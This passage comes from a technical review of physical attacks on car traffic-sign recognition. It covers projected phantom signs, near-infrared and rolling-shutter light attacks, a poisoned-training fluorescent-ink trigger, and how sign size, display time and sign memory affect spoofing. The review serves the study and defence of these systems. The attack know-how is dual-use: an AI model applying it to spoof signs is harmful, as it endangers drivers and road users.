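| Electronic limit of 30 and German minimum speed of 30 | Ring around the electronic limit | A lot, since the minimum-speed sign is blue |
| American speed limit and advisory speed for a bend | Wording and proportions | A lot, since one is white and the other yellow |

A system that ignores colour can mistake other signs for speed limits. The German end-of-limit sign is a round black, grey and white sign with a number on it. A system that accepts a black-and-white 80 as a limit has to detect the diagonal strokes on this sign, or it will report a limit where one ends. The minimum-speed sign has white digits on a dark blue disc, which in greyscale looks much like an electronic speed limit with a faint ring.

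However, colour does not help distinguish one speed limit from another. This may be the simplest reason why the 630 PRO still read the number when the colours were wrong, but it does not explain why the detector accepted the sign.

### Colours that only the camera records

A driver with a clear view would probably notice that a speed limit sign had no red ring, but might not have time to if the sign appeared very briefly. Other differences between what the camera records and what the driver sees are harder to notice because they involve a colour that people cannot see. Researchers have tested this on real signs by changing the light on or in front of them. Most of these tests made a classifier misread a genuine sign, so they are evidence about colour vision more than about whether a camera accepts a fake sign.

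Near-infrared light is the clearest example. Human vision ends at a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, while typical camera sensors respond up to about 1,000. The camera's colour filters let some of this light through, and the camera records it as red, purple or magenta, depending on the sensor. Kühr and colleagues tested 12 trained models on a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign, using a camera without an infrared filter. At 5 m most models still read the stop sign correctly, but from 10 m most misread one or both signs in a large share of frames. With the infrared light switched off, the models made almost no errors.

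The researchers also drove towards the 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park at up to 10 km/h. Over five runs, five of the seven models misread at least 58% of the frames, while the other two misread between 23% and 64%. They did not test a production car, and the method does not work in bright daylight, when the camera's exposure is too short. An infrared filter on the same camera removed the effect, and two models that had misread every frame then read every frame correctly.

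*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports outdoor tests of this kind, with a car approaching from 30 m at 10 and 30 km/h. According to the paper, the results should apply to other sensors because their sensitivity to near-infrared light is very similar. That is reasonable for bare sensors, but the filter test shows that the outcome also depends on whether the camera has a filter. A car maker may leave the filter out to improve night vision, so the risk depends on the particular car's camera.

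Rapidly changing light can also produce colours that only the camera records. Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used a camera with 1,088 rows and a delay of 30 microseconds between rows, so the last row starts about 33 milliseconds after the first. If the light changes colour during that time, different rows record different colours and the sign appears striped in the image. A person sees only the blend, because the colours change too fast for the eye to follow.

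Guo and colleagues drove a real car past a stop sign at about 10 km/h in partly cloudy daylight. In the best run without any access to the car, a classifier trained on the German benchmark misread the sign as the same wrong type in 94% of frames. On average, 73% to 82% of frames had an error of any kind, depending on how much the researchers knew about the classifier. The detector still found the sign accurately, so the error arose in the classifier.

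Random coloured stripes caused almost no errors in the same test. This fits the Mobileye result fairly well, because a classifier can tolerate many wrong colours and still fail on a few carefully chosen patterns. But the stripes also change brightness, so the study does not isolate colour.

In stationary tests at 16 m, the stripes could make a 30 limit sign look like an 80 limit sign in nearly every frame, and an 80 limit sign look like an end-of-80-limit sign in about 90% of frames. The give-way sign was much harder to disguise. Guo and colleagues suggest that its upside-down triangle protected it, but the stop sign's octagon is equally distinctive and did not prevent errors.

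The evidence from fluorescent ink is weaker. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) marked signs with an ink that is transparent in normal light and glows red under an ultraviolet lamp. They took 104 pictures with a phone from 5 m away at 1,000 lux, and the models gave the intended wrong answer in at least 94% of them. In some tests, the models identified a blank sign as a stop sign. But the researchers had tampered with the training data to make the models react to this mark. People can also see the glow, and the researchers relied on its resemblance to graffiti to avoid suspicion. The study shows that training can make a coloured mark determine a model's answer, but it doesn't show that the camera detected a colour that a person would miss.

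A camera system may process colours differently from a person, even when both receive the same visible light. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) found that the colour representations of image-recognition networks did not match human colour perception. One network grouped images by colour no better than a simple algorithm using only greyscale information. The study did not use traffic signs, but it is a reason not to assume that the car will reject a sign whose colours look obviously wrong to a driver.

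## Size: small signs, distance and the limits of one camera

A sign's outline and colours stay much the same in the camera's image as the car approaches, but its size grows, so a system can't simply require a genuine sign to fill a certain number of pixels. To check whether a sign is the right size, the system also has to work out how far away it is, which is difficult with one camera.

### The diameter test

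Nassi and colleagues projected speed-limit signs of five diameters and measured how far away the car was when the 630 PRO detected them. The device never detected a sign less than 16 cm across, but it detected the larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 m away. The researchers plot the average and range for each diameter but don't state the values or explain how they measured the distance.

The 16 cm limit is approximate because the tests covered only five diameters. The real limit could be anywhere between the smallest sign that worked and the next size down. A brighter projector or a darker evening might also have changed it.

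Real signs are much larger than 16 cm. Under German rules, round signs are 42, 60 or 75 cm across, with larger signs on faster roads. The standard American speed limit sign for an ordinary two-lane road is 24 by 30 inches (61 by 76 cm). A 16 cm sign, about the size of a side plate, has roughly a quarter of the diameter of a 60 cm sign and 7% of its area.

The advertisement test in *bAdvertisement* gives some independent support. Nassi and colleagues found that the 630 PRO reported two numbers in a lottery advertisement on the back of a car as speed limits. They don't give the printed size, but the advertisement had a row of at least five numbers, so on a car about 1.8 m wide, each number could have been at most 36 cm wide.

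Ars Technica wrote that the system was "perfectly willing to detect signs of the wrong color and size". This is true of signs that are too small, down to about 16 cm, but it wrongly suggests that size and colour gave the same result. The device accepted every version in the colour test but detected none of the smallest signs in the diameter test, which measured how size affected detection distance rather than whether the device accepted a wrong size. A more accurate summary is that the device accepts signs much smaller than real ones, but probably only when the car is close to them.

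### Why one image does not show the true size

The angular size of a sign is the angle it fills in the camera's view. For a sign of diameter D that faces the camera at distance d, the angle is

θ = 2 arctan(D / 2d)

A 16 cm sign at 5 m fills about 1.8 degrees. So does a 60 cm sign at 18.75 m, because it is 3.75 times as wide and 3.75 times as far away. The width of the sign's image in pixels is roughly

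w = f D / d

where f is the camera's focal length divided by the width of one pixel. Guo and colleagues use the same relationship to calculate how much of a camera's sensor a sign will cover.

The two signs appear equally wide on any camera. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon, 2025) describes a General Motors research camera with a focal length of 16 mm and pixels 3.45 micrometres wide, which makes f about 4,640 pixels. Both signs would be about 148 pixels wide on that camera, and 32 pixels wide on a camera with a wider view and an f of 1,000 pixels. If the small sign is an exact copy of the large one, its digits and ring also have the same width in the image, so no measurement of the sign within a single image can distinguish the two.

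Software can estimate distance from a single image if it already has the size of something in view. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) does this with number plates, because regulations fix the size of the plate and its characters. *Knowledge-Driven Dimension Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) describes a similar method for traffic signs, which uses parts of known size to calculate the size of other parts. For example, it assumes that lettering is 300 mm high on ordinary road signs and 500 mm on highway signs. Using the wrong height would make the results wrong by a factor of about 1.7.

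These methods don't help expose a fake sign, because they assume that the reference object is genuine. A system that mistook the 16 cm sign for a standard 60 cm one would calculate a distance of 18.75 m instead of 5 m. That distance wouldn't look suspicious, since real signs are often that far away.

A system might also use the surroundings as a reference, for instance by comparing the sign with the road surface or the horizon to detect that it seems too close for its apparent size. But the system would have to allow for the camera's tilt and the slope of the road, which, as Guo and colleagues point out, also affect where a sign appears in the image.

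### Why the smallest signs may have failed

The layout of the test could have produced the 16 cm limit, even if the 630 PRO has no rule against very small signs. If the camera only needs a sign to fill 1.8 degrees of its view, a 10 cm sign should work from about 3.1 m. But the projector stood 2.5 m in front of the screen, so the driver probably had to stop or turn before the car got that close.

The device may also have had too little time to read small signs. A small sign becomes readable only when the car is close, and a car covers 5 m in about 0.7 seconds at the test speed and in 0.36 seconds at 50 km/h. If the device needs the same reading in several frames, the car may reach the sign before the device has enough of them. Any processing delay also makes the measured detection distance shorter than the distance at which the sign first became readable. At the test speed, a delay of 0.2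 seconds would take off 1.4 m, which is a much larger relative error for a sign detected at 5 m than for one detected at 16 m.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of the largest sign's size. If the 5 m distance belongs to the 16 cm sign, which the researchers don't state, a sign that the device detected from 16 m would be about 51 cm across. The test may therefore have included no sign larger than a standard one, and it doesn't show how the device would respond to a much oversized one.

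### Working out size from the car's movement

A single camera can recover a sign's true size if the car is moving and the system knows how far it has travelled. A nearby sign grows quickly in the image as the car approaches, while a distant one grows slowly. If the image grows from w₁ to w₂ pixels while the car travels s metres straight towards the sign, the remaining distance is

d₂ = s w₁ / (w₂ − w₁)

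and the diameter is

D = w₂ d₂ / f

In the earlier example, both signs start out 32 pixels wide on a camera with an f of 1,000 pixels. After the car has travelled 1 m, the 16 cm sign is 4 m away and has grown by 8 pixels, to 40. The 60 cm sign is 17.75 m away and has grown by only 1.8 pixels, to 33.8. For the small sign, the first formula gives a distance of 1 × 32 / 8 = 4 m, and the second gives a width of 40 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.16 m.

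In practice, blur and pixel edges make the widths uncertain. The table shows the diameters a system could calculate if its measurement of the growth were wrong by up to 1 pixel in either direction.

| Distance travelled | Time at 25 km/h | Result for the 16 cm sign | Result for the 60 cm sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 m | 0.07 s | 13 to 22 cm | 28 cm or more, with no upper limit |
| 1 m | 0.14 s | 15 to 18 cm | 40 to 131 cm |
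| 2 m | 0.29 s | about 16 cm | 49 to 79 cm |

The method is much more precise for the small sign, because that sign is closer and its image grows faster. This helps detect fakes. After 1 m of travel, a system couldn't tell whether the real sign was 42, 60 or 75 cm across, but it could safely reject anything below 30 cm.

Short displays make the check harder. The first row of the table covers an image shown for a tenth of a second to a camera recording 30 frames a second. The camera would capture about three frames, and at 25 km/h the car would travel 46 cm between the first and the last. The results for the two signs are just separate with an error of 1 pixel, but with an error of 2 pixels they would overlap, and the system could mistake one sign for the other.

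Low speed has a similar effect, since the calculation depends on the distance travelled. At 5 km/h, the car needs about 0.7 seconds to travel 1 m, and when the car is stationary, the method can't determine the sign's size. An error in the travelled distance matters less, because it changes the diameter in proportion. If the system overestimates the distance by 5%, the calculated diameter is 5% too large. The calculation also assumes that the sign stands still. If the sign is on a vehicle driving ahead at the same speed, its image doesn't grow, and the formula gives no meaningful diameter.

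*Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* lists the rate at which an object grows in the image among the cues that camera systems have used to estimate distance, along with vehicle width, the shadow under a vehicle and the horizon. The 630 PRO could have used this growth rate in the diameter test, assuming the sign stayed on the screen while the car approached. Because the device still accepted a 16 cm sign, it probably either doesn't calculate the true diameter or accepts a very wide range of diameters.

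### How well detectors read small signs

A system without a size check will still miss a sign whose image is too small to read. The minimum readable size depends on the camera, the detector and the training images.

*Detection of the Group of Traffic Signs with Central Slice Theorem* (2019) tested an algorithm on pictures of speed-limit and end-of-limit signs that were only 20 by 20 pixels, which corresponded to a distance of about 25 m. The pictures were so blurred that the five thin lines across an end-of-limit sign had merged into one, and some signs were hard to identify even by eye. If those signs were 60 cm across, a 16 cm sign would appear just as small from about 6.7 m. This is close to the shortest detection distance in the Mobileye test, so a lack of pixels could plausibly explain why a small sign worked only at close range.

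Bar-Shalom and colleagues studied small objects with a more recent detector, YOLOv8n. They trained it on about 41,000 computer-generated road scenes with European signs and traffic lights, and grouped the results by each object's size in the image. Objects up to 32 pixels wide were difficult for the detector. Part of the difficulty may come from the training set, where only about 1% of objects were 23 pixels wide or less and another 19% were between 23 and 32 pixels.

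The researchers also varied the shape and size of the lens opening and the amount of electronic noise in the images. The lens opening made no significant difference to precision. Noise mostly had little effect on small objects until it reached the highest level, which corresponded to very strong amplification of a dark image.

On their camera, a sign 62 cm wide shrinks to 32 pixels at about 93 m, while a 16 cm sign would do so at about 24 m. At 5 m, the smaller sign would therefore appear far larger in the image than the sizes that gave the detector trouble. A sharper camera helps a car read genuine signs earlier, but it also lets the car read miniature ones from farther away.

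The type of detector matters too. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) describes a comparison in which YOLOv2 and SSD were among the fastest detectors, but SSD was less suitable for small signs. Two detectors running on the same camera could therefore differ in the smallest sign they can detect.

Researchers now often test detectors on small signs. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, notes that signs in the widely used TT100K collection are extremely small relative to the whole picture because the pictures are wide-angle panoramas. *Contrastive Learning-Driven Traffic Sign Perception* (2025) reports that its detector found 88.9% of the signs in this collection and that 91.8% of its detections were correct. These figures are averages over signs of different sizes, so they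 don't show how quickly performance falls as signs get smaller.

Vision-language models may be less sensitive to distance, at least over short ranges. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) tested small models on computer-generated scenes with objects at different distances. The Qwen models' accuracy at recognising traffic signs barely changed up to 30 m, although most models got worse almost steadily with distance on several other tasks. The paper suggests that the Qwen models may be good at reading text in images. Real scenes with glare, rain and motion blur would probably be harder.

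These results make it unlikely that 16 cm is a general limit. Newer cameras and detectors can probably read smaller signs than the 630 PRO could, so a system meant to reject miniature signs needs an explicit check of their true size.

### Whether any commercial system checks size

There seems to be no published test in which a commercial system rejected a sign because its true size was implausible. The closest evidence of such a check is the circle search in the Mobileye patent by Stein and colleagues, but that search limits the sign's size in pixels, not its physical diameter. A real sign can be near or far, so the range has to be wide, and a 16 cm sign falls within it once the car is close enough.

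A direct test would compare a miniature sign with a full-sized one at distances where both appear the same size to the camera. If the system accepted both equally often in a single still image, but only the full-sized sign when the car was moving, that would be good evidence that it calculates true size from motion. The Ben-Gurion researchers measured only how close the car had to be, so their results can't show whether the system checks true size or just needs more pixels to recognise a small sign.

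## Display time: how brief an image the systems accepted

A projected sign, unlike a metal one, can disappear after a fraction of a second, so Nassi and colleagues also tested how short a display the 630 PRO would accept. They found that it accepted signs shown for 100 ms but not for less.

### The Mobileye result

Nassi and colleagues based this result on only a few experiments, and they don't state which shorter times they tried or how often the 100 ms display worked. So 100 ms is the shortest display known to have worked at least once. If the next shorter time they tried was 50 ms, the device might also accept 70 ms. It might also occasionally accept a display time that failed in a few trials.

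The researchers suggest that shorter displays failed "probably due to the frame per second rate" of the camera. The frame rate must play some part, because the camera cannot record a sign that appears and disappears between two exposures, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A camera recording 30 frames a second would catch a 50 ms display in one or two frames, yet the device did not accept it. Either the device analyses far fewer than 30 frames a second, or it needs the sign to appear in more than one of them.

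### The Tesla test

The Ben-Gurion researchers later ran a more systematic test on a Tesla Model X, whose Autopilot system can steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises. They placed a white screen 2 m in front of the car and projected images onto it at 24 frames a second, so each frame lasted about 42 ms.

The researchers made 24 videos of a stop sign. The sign lasted one frame in the first video, two in the second, and so on up to 24 frames, a full second. Within each video the sign appeared once a second, starting one frame later each time, until it had started at every frame that let it finish within the second. The starting frame matters because the projector and the car's camera are not synchronised, so the same display can fall across more or fewer camera frames depending on when it begins.

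A sign shown for k frames can start at 25 − k different points within a second. The one-frame sign therefore appeared 24 times, the ten-frame sign 15 times and the 24-frame sign once. Across all durations, there were 300 presentations. For each duration, the researchers divided the number of detections by the number of presentations.

The researchers report that the car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 ms. This almost certainly refers to the ten-frame sign, which lasted 416.7 ms. The next shorter display lasted 375 ms, so detection could have become reliable anywhere between the two. They graph the success rates for shorter displays, but their text gives only the point where the rate reached 100%. The lower success rates are just as important, since a 200 ms sign that worked half the time would still be a problem.

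The researchers mention no driving in this test, and the car must have been stationary or nearly so because the screen was only 2 m ahead. The sign therefore stayed large, sharp and in the same place in every camera frame. On the road, a sign starts small and may be blurred, so a moving car might need a longer display.

The tests of the Mobileye device and the Tesla don't show which accepts a brief image more readily. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"*, a security company's account of a 2021 talk by the researchers, compares about 125 ms for the Mobileye device with 400 ms for the Tesla and treats both as response times, which would make the Tesla about three times slower. But the Tesla figure is the shortest display that always worked, while the Mobileye figure is the shortest that worked either at all or at some unstated rate. The tests also used different signs,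 and only the Mobileye car was certainly moving.

### What 15 detections out of 15 can show

A perfect score in a small test does not prove a perfect success rate. If the car detects a sign with probability p each time, the chance of n detections in a row is pⁿ. The lowest value of p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 presentations this gives 0.82, so the ten-frame result supports a true rate of at least about 82%, with 95% confidence, if the researchers ran each video once and the presentations were independent. The same calculation gives weaker bounds for signs shown for longer, because there were fewer presentations.

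| Frames | Duration | Presentations | Lowest rate supported if the car detected all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 417 ms | 15 | 82% |
| 12 | 500 ms | 13 | 79% |
| 15 | 625 ms | 10 | 74% |
| 18 | 750 ms | 7 | 65% |
| 21 | 875 ms | 4 | 47% |
| 24 | 1,000 ms | 1 | 5% |

The 5% in the last row results from the study's design and is no reason to think the car misses signs shown for a second. A longer display gives the camera at least as many frames, so the evidence from ten frames also applies to longer displays. The researchers showed signs for ten frames or more 120 times in total. If the car detected all of them, its average detection rate across those durations was probably at least 97.5%. But this average is weak evidence about the ten-frame sign, which the car would be most likely to miss. To support a rate of 95% at a single duration, the researchers would have needed 59 detections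 in a row.

The presentations may not have been independent. Successive signs began 25 projector frames apart, or about 1.04 seconds. A camera running at exactly 30 frames a second would record 31.25 frames in that time, so each sign would start a quarter of a frame later in the camera's frame cycle than the one before. The timing would repeat every four presentations, so the 15 presentations would include only four different timings. In practice, slight drift between the projector and camera clocks would add some variety.

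It is also unclear how the researchers counted separate detections. The blank interval was 625 ms between ten-frame signs and 208 ms between 20-frame signs. A car can keep a sign on its display after the image has gone. If the symbol stayed on through the blank interval, an observer could not tell whether the car had detected the second sign or was still displaying the first. This would inflate the success rate most for the signs shown for longer, which had the shortest gaps.

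### How frame sampling produces a threshold

A simple model shows how a limit such as 100 or 416 ms could arise. Suppose a system analyses f frames a second at regular intervals, needs the sign in m consecutive frames, and never misreads one. The first and last of those frames are m − 1 intervals apart, so a shorter display can't cover them all. A display of m intervals always covers enough frames, whenever it starts. Between these limits, acceptance depends on timing. For a display lasting T seconds, the chance of acceptance P is

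P = 0, if T is at most (m − 1)/f

P = fT − (m − 1), if T is between (m − 1)/f and m/f

P = 1, if T is at least m/f

The internal rules of both systems are unknown, so any values of f and m are only illustrations. Three combinations that would make the 630 PRO accept every 100 ms display are:

| Frames analysed per second | Frames needed | Never accepted up to | Chance at 50 ms | Chance at 75 ms |
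|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 ms | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 2 | 50 ms | 0% | 50% |
| 30 | 3 | 67 ms | 0% | 25% |

The first row, which assumes that only the frame rate sets the limit, fits the reported failures worst. A device limited in this way would accept half of all 50 ms displays, so the researchers would probably have had some success with shorter times unless they made very few attempts. The other two rows fit better, but a 75 ms display would still work occasionally. The 100 ms result also doesn't prove that 100 ms always works. A device that analysed 15 frames a second and needed two frames would accept only half of the 100 ms displays, which is compatible with everything Nassi and colleagues report.

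For the Tesla, the model must predict that an image shown for 417 ms is always accepted, but that one shown for 375 ms is not always accepted. A system analysing 30 frames a second would need 12 frames to accept an image, and would never accept one shown for 367 ms or less. A system analysing 12 frames a second would need five, and would never accept an image shown for 333 ms or less. In both cases the success rate would rise from 0 to 100% within one frame interval.

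Real systems misread some frames, so acceptance rises more gradually with display time. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) found in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the sign-recognition models they compared scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on continuous video than on still images. Suppose a system analyses 30 frames a second, has a 50% chance of reading the sign correctly in each, and reports it after any three correct readings. If errors in different frames are independent, the system's chance of accepting the sign is about 27% at 125 ms, 81% at 250 ms and 98% at 417 ms.

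This system would have about a 79% chance of a perfect score on the 15 ten-frame presentations and about a 62% chance on the 16 nine-frame ones. It could easily have produced the reported Tesla result, even though it needs only three readings and sometimes accepts a sign displayed for 125 ms. The 416 ms figure therefore doesn't show that the Tesla requires a long run of frames or that it is safe from shorter displays.

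### The screen demonstration

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues also showed the Tesla a brief sign while it was driving (*Demo*, 2021). With permission, they placed a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road to stand in for a digital billboard. It played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in one corner for 500 ms. The car approached with Autopilot on, identified the stop sign and stopped in the road.

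A widescreen television of that size is about 52 cm high, so the sign must have been smaller than a standard American stop sign, which is 76 cm across. The demonstration shows that a small, brief image on a screen can stop a moving car. The researchers don't report how many attempts they made, so the success rate is unknown.

*Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a WIRED article that the university research group Cyber@BGU reposted, quotes Tesla's reply to the researchers. Tesla said that Autopilot is only for a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over, and did not dispute the result in the quoted passage. An attentive driver can override a needless stop, but may not know why the car is braking if the sign has already disappeared.

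### Conflicting figures

Accounts of this research give several display times, and some of them disagree.

| System | Display time | Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO | 100 ms | Projector, car at about 25 km/h | Enough, shorter displays failed |
| Mobileye 630 PRO | 125 ms | Later accounts of the projector and billboard work | Enough, no success rate |
| Tesla Model X | 416 ms | Projector, screen 2 m ahead | Always detected above this time |
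| Tesla Model X | 500 ms | Television on a road | Car stopped |
| Tesla Model X | 125 ms | Summary on the project's web page | Car stopped |

The two Mobileye figures are probably compatible. Three frames last 100 ms at 30 frames a second and 125 ms at 24 frames a second. A projector running at 24 frames a second can't show an image for exactly 100 ms, because two frames last only 83 ms. If the group first used video at 30 frames a second and later used the slower projector, the same three-frame sign would account for both figures, but the papers don't confirm this. Even if it is right, it would not mean that the device needs three frames from its own camera.

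The Tesla figures are harder to reconcile. On the *Phantom of the ADAS* project page, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues state that a 125 ms stop sign in a billboard advertisement made the car stop. *Demo* gives 500 ms for what appears to be the same demonstration, and Cyber@BGU also mentions a half-second sign. Paganini (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, reproduced an early version of the project page in January 2020. That version already gave 125 ms for a sign in an advertisement, but described no Tesla billboard test. The figure most likely belonged to the Mobileye demonstration and was included in the Tesla summary by mistake. A Tesla might still accept a 125 ms sign some of the time, but the project page is weak evidence that one did.

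*Demo* describes the sign as lasting "nine consecutive frames (500 ms)", which would require video at 18 frames a second. Nine frames last 375 ms at the more usual rate of 24 frames a second and 300 ms at 30. So either the frame count or the duration is wrong, and the sign may have been displayed for less than the 416 ms at which detection became reliable.

The shortest reported display time is 100 ms. The abstract of the group's conference paper, *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), describes objects that appear "for a few milliseconds", but "a fraction of a second" would be accurate. A 5 ms display would overlap at most one or two exposures of a camera recording 30 frames per second, and would usually leave a faint image or none.

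### Distance travelled and the cost of waiting

Designers could block brief images by making the system wait longer before it reports a sign. Kaspersky converts the display times into distance at 60 km/h, which gives about 2 m for the Mobileye device and almost 7 m for the Tesla. At other speeds the car travels these distances:

| Display time | At 50 km/h | At 90 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
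| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 2.5 m | 3.6 m |
| 125 ms | 1.7 m | 3.1 m | 4.5 m |
| 417 ms | 5.8 m | 10.4 m | 15.0 m |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m | 12.5 m | 18.1 m |
| 1,000 ms | 13.9 m | 25.0 m | 36.1 m |

For a speed limit, a delay of this size is usually tolerable, since the EU rule allows up to 2.0 seconds after the car passes the sign. A stop sign allows less delay. Braking from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² takes about 32 m, and if the confirmation time were extended from 100 ms to one second, the car would travel another 12.5 m before braking started.

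The larger drawback of requiring a longer view is that the system misses more genuine signs. If a camera can read a sign from 40 m away until the car is 10 m from it, the sign is readable for 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h, 1.2 seconds at 90 km/h and 0.8 seconds at 130 km/h. A system that needs one second of continuous view would miss every such sign at 130 km/h. At 90 km/h it would miss any sign that a lorry briefly hid halfway through the approach. The EU approval tests include signs in clear view for as little as 1.0 second, so a system that waited much longer than that could fail the tests.

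*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for roadworks that illustrates the trade-off. The system had to track a speed-limit sign for at least 15 frames, with the same reading in at least 80% of them. It ran at about 15 frames a second, so this took roughly one second. Under the sampling model, it could never accept a 500 ms display.

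In 35 minutes of driving, 95.45% of the limits the system reported were correct, but it reported only 53.85% of the genuine ones. These percentages fit 21 correct reports, one false report and 18 missed signs. The system never reported one speed limit as another. This trade-off would suit a system that can brake the car by itself, but a driver who relied on it for the current limit would often have no reading or an old one.

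Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues did not test a shorter wait, so it is unclear whether the long wait caused all 18 misses. The 80% rule could also have contributed. If the system read each frame correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, a given run of 15 frames would meet it only about 65% of the time.

Frames are even less likely to agree when the sign is electronic. Its lights switch on and off too fast for people to notice, but a camera can capture a frame while some of them are off, leaving parts of the digits missing. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues note that one method for recovering the number combines several frames but produces only about one result every two seconds. A strict rule against brief or inconsistent images would therefore reject some genuine electronic signs.

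### Voting without a long wait

Some systems compare frames without delaying the first report. The system by Mishra and colleagues stores the five most recent readings of each sign it is tracking and outputs the most common one. Once a reading has appeared often enough with high average confidence, the system locks it and changes it only after strong contrary evidence. The method raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over single-frame readings and took only 0.07 ms of computing time per analysed frame.

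The system outputs a reading before locking it, so a brief spoofed sign could produce a false report even if it disappeared too soon to be locked. To prevent this, a designer would have to withhold the report until the reading is locked. The system processed 13.25 frames a second when it analysed every frame. At that rate, if all five readings had to agree, the sampling model predicts that the system would reject displays of up to 302 ms and accept all those of 377 ms or longer. That is close to the Tesla figure, although there is no evidence that the Tesla uses such a rule.

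The lock also applies separately to each tracked sign. Once the car has recognised a genuine sign, the lock makes it harder for a brief change in that sign's appearance to alter the reading. A spoofed sign that appears elsewhere in the image starts with no locked reading to overcome.

Withholding the report would force a brief spoofed sign to last longer, which gives the driver a better chance to notice it.

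### Newer cars

Recent tests on production cars have not measured display time. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests in which cars from two leading brands were driven past spoofed signs, ten times for each car and scenario. An observer in the back seat watched the displays, and the cars accepted the signs in 97% of all runs. But the signs stayed in place while the cars drove past, so even a car that waited a full second before reporting a sign might have accepted them.

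## What happens after the image has gone

A 100 ms image causes only a brief false report if the car discards a sign as soon as it disappears, but the report can far outlast the image if the car keeps the sign in memory.

Cars can remember signs in two ways. Tracking links the images of a sign from one frame to the next, so the car can keep its reading when a lorry briefly hides the sign. Tracking usually keeps a lost sign for no more than about 3 seconds. Spatial memorization stores the sign's type and position with no time limit, and the car clears them only after passing that position.

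At 50 km/h, a car covers about 42 m in 3 seconds, so on an open road the two designs will often give the same result. They differ in slow or stationary traffic, where a car with spatial memorization could still report a sign that disappeared a minute ago.

### The memory test

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models for this kind of memory in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). They list five candidates (the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson) but don't reveal which four they used, under an agreement with the manufacturers. They call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both.

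The test had three steps:

1. With the car stationary, the researchers showed it a real sign at the roadside ahead for 1 or 3 seconds.
2. They hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds.
3. They drove past the place where the sign had been and watched the car's display.

A stored stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the sign's location. A stored speed limit appeared only as the car was passing the location, when the roadside was already empty, because all three cars that read speed limits display a new one only when they are about halfway past the sign. The table shows how many of three runs ended with the sign still in the car's memory.

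| Car | Sign | Shown for | Hidden for 20 s | Hidden for 40 s | Hidden for 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 1 s | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| C1 | Stop | 3 s | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| C2 | Stop | 1 s | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C2 | Stop | 3 s | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C2 | Speed limit | 1 s | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C2 | Speed limit | 3 s | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
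| C3 and C4, each | Speed limit | 1 s | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C3 and C4, each | Speed limit | 3 s | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three runs in one setting are weak evidence, but the results agree across settings. If the display time and the wait made no difference, the runs can be pooled, which gives 18 for each car and type of sign. Eighteen successes out of 18 support a true rate of at least about 85%, with 95% confidence. The result for C1 shows only that its memory lasts less than 20 seconds, so C1 may well use ordinary tracking.

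Spatial memorization makes sense for genuine signs. A stop sign applies until the car reaches it, even if a van blocks the view. A new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, and showing a higher limit too early would encourage the driver to speed.

How the cars located the sign is less clear. They were stationary while it was in view, so they couldn't have calculated its distance from their own movement. They may have estimated it from a standard sign size, the surroundings or a second source of distance data. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a car that relied on a standard size would record a miniature fake as farther ahead than it was and keep reporting a false stop sign for longer than it should.

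### Why memory favours false signs

An appearing attack makes a system report a sign that is not there, and a hiding attack makes it miss a real one. Spatial memorization makes appearing attacks easier because the car remembers a false sign after accepting it just once during the approach. It makes hiding attacks harder because the attacker has to make the car miss the real sign at every moment, since a single correct reading is enough for the car to store it.

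Suppose the approach contains n separate moments at which the car could store a sign, and the attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others. The chances of success over the whole approach are

appearing attack: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

hiding attack: pⁿ

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the appearing attack succeeds about 97% of the time and the hiding attack about 0.0006%. To succeed on half of all approaches with the same n, the appearing attack would need a p of about 0.07 and the hiding attack about 0.93.

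A car's memory of signs doesn't make it more likely to accept a fake at any given moment.

Wang and colleagues use a more detailed version of this model, in which the success rate can change with distance. They divide the approach into stretches of length v × t, where v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. A hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch, and an appearing attack in at least one. If there are m independent stretches, with success rates h₁ to hₘ for hiding and a₁ to aₘ for appearing, this gives

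hiding attack: h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

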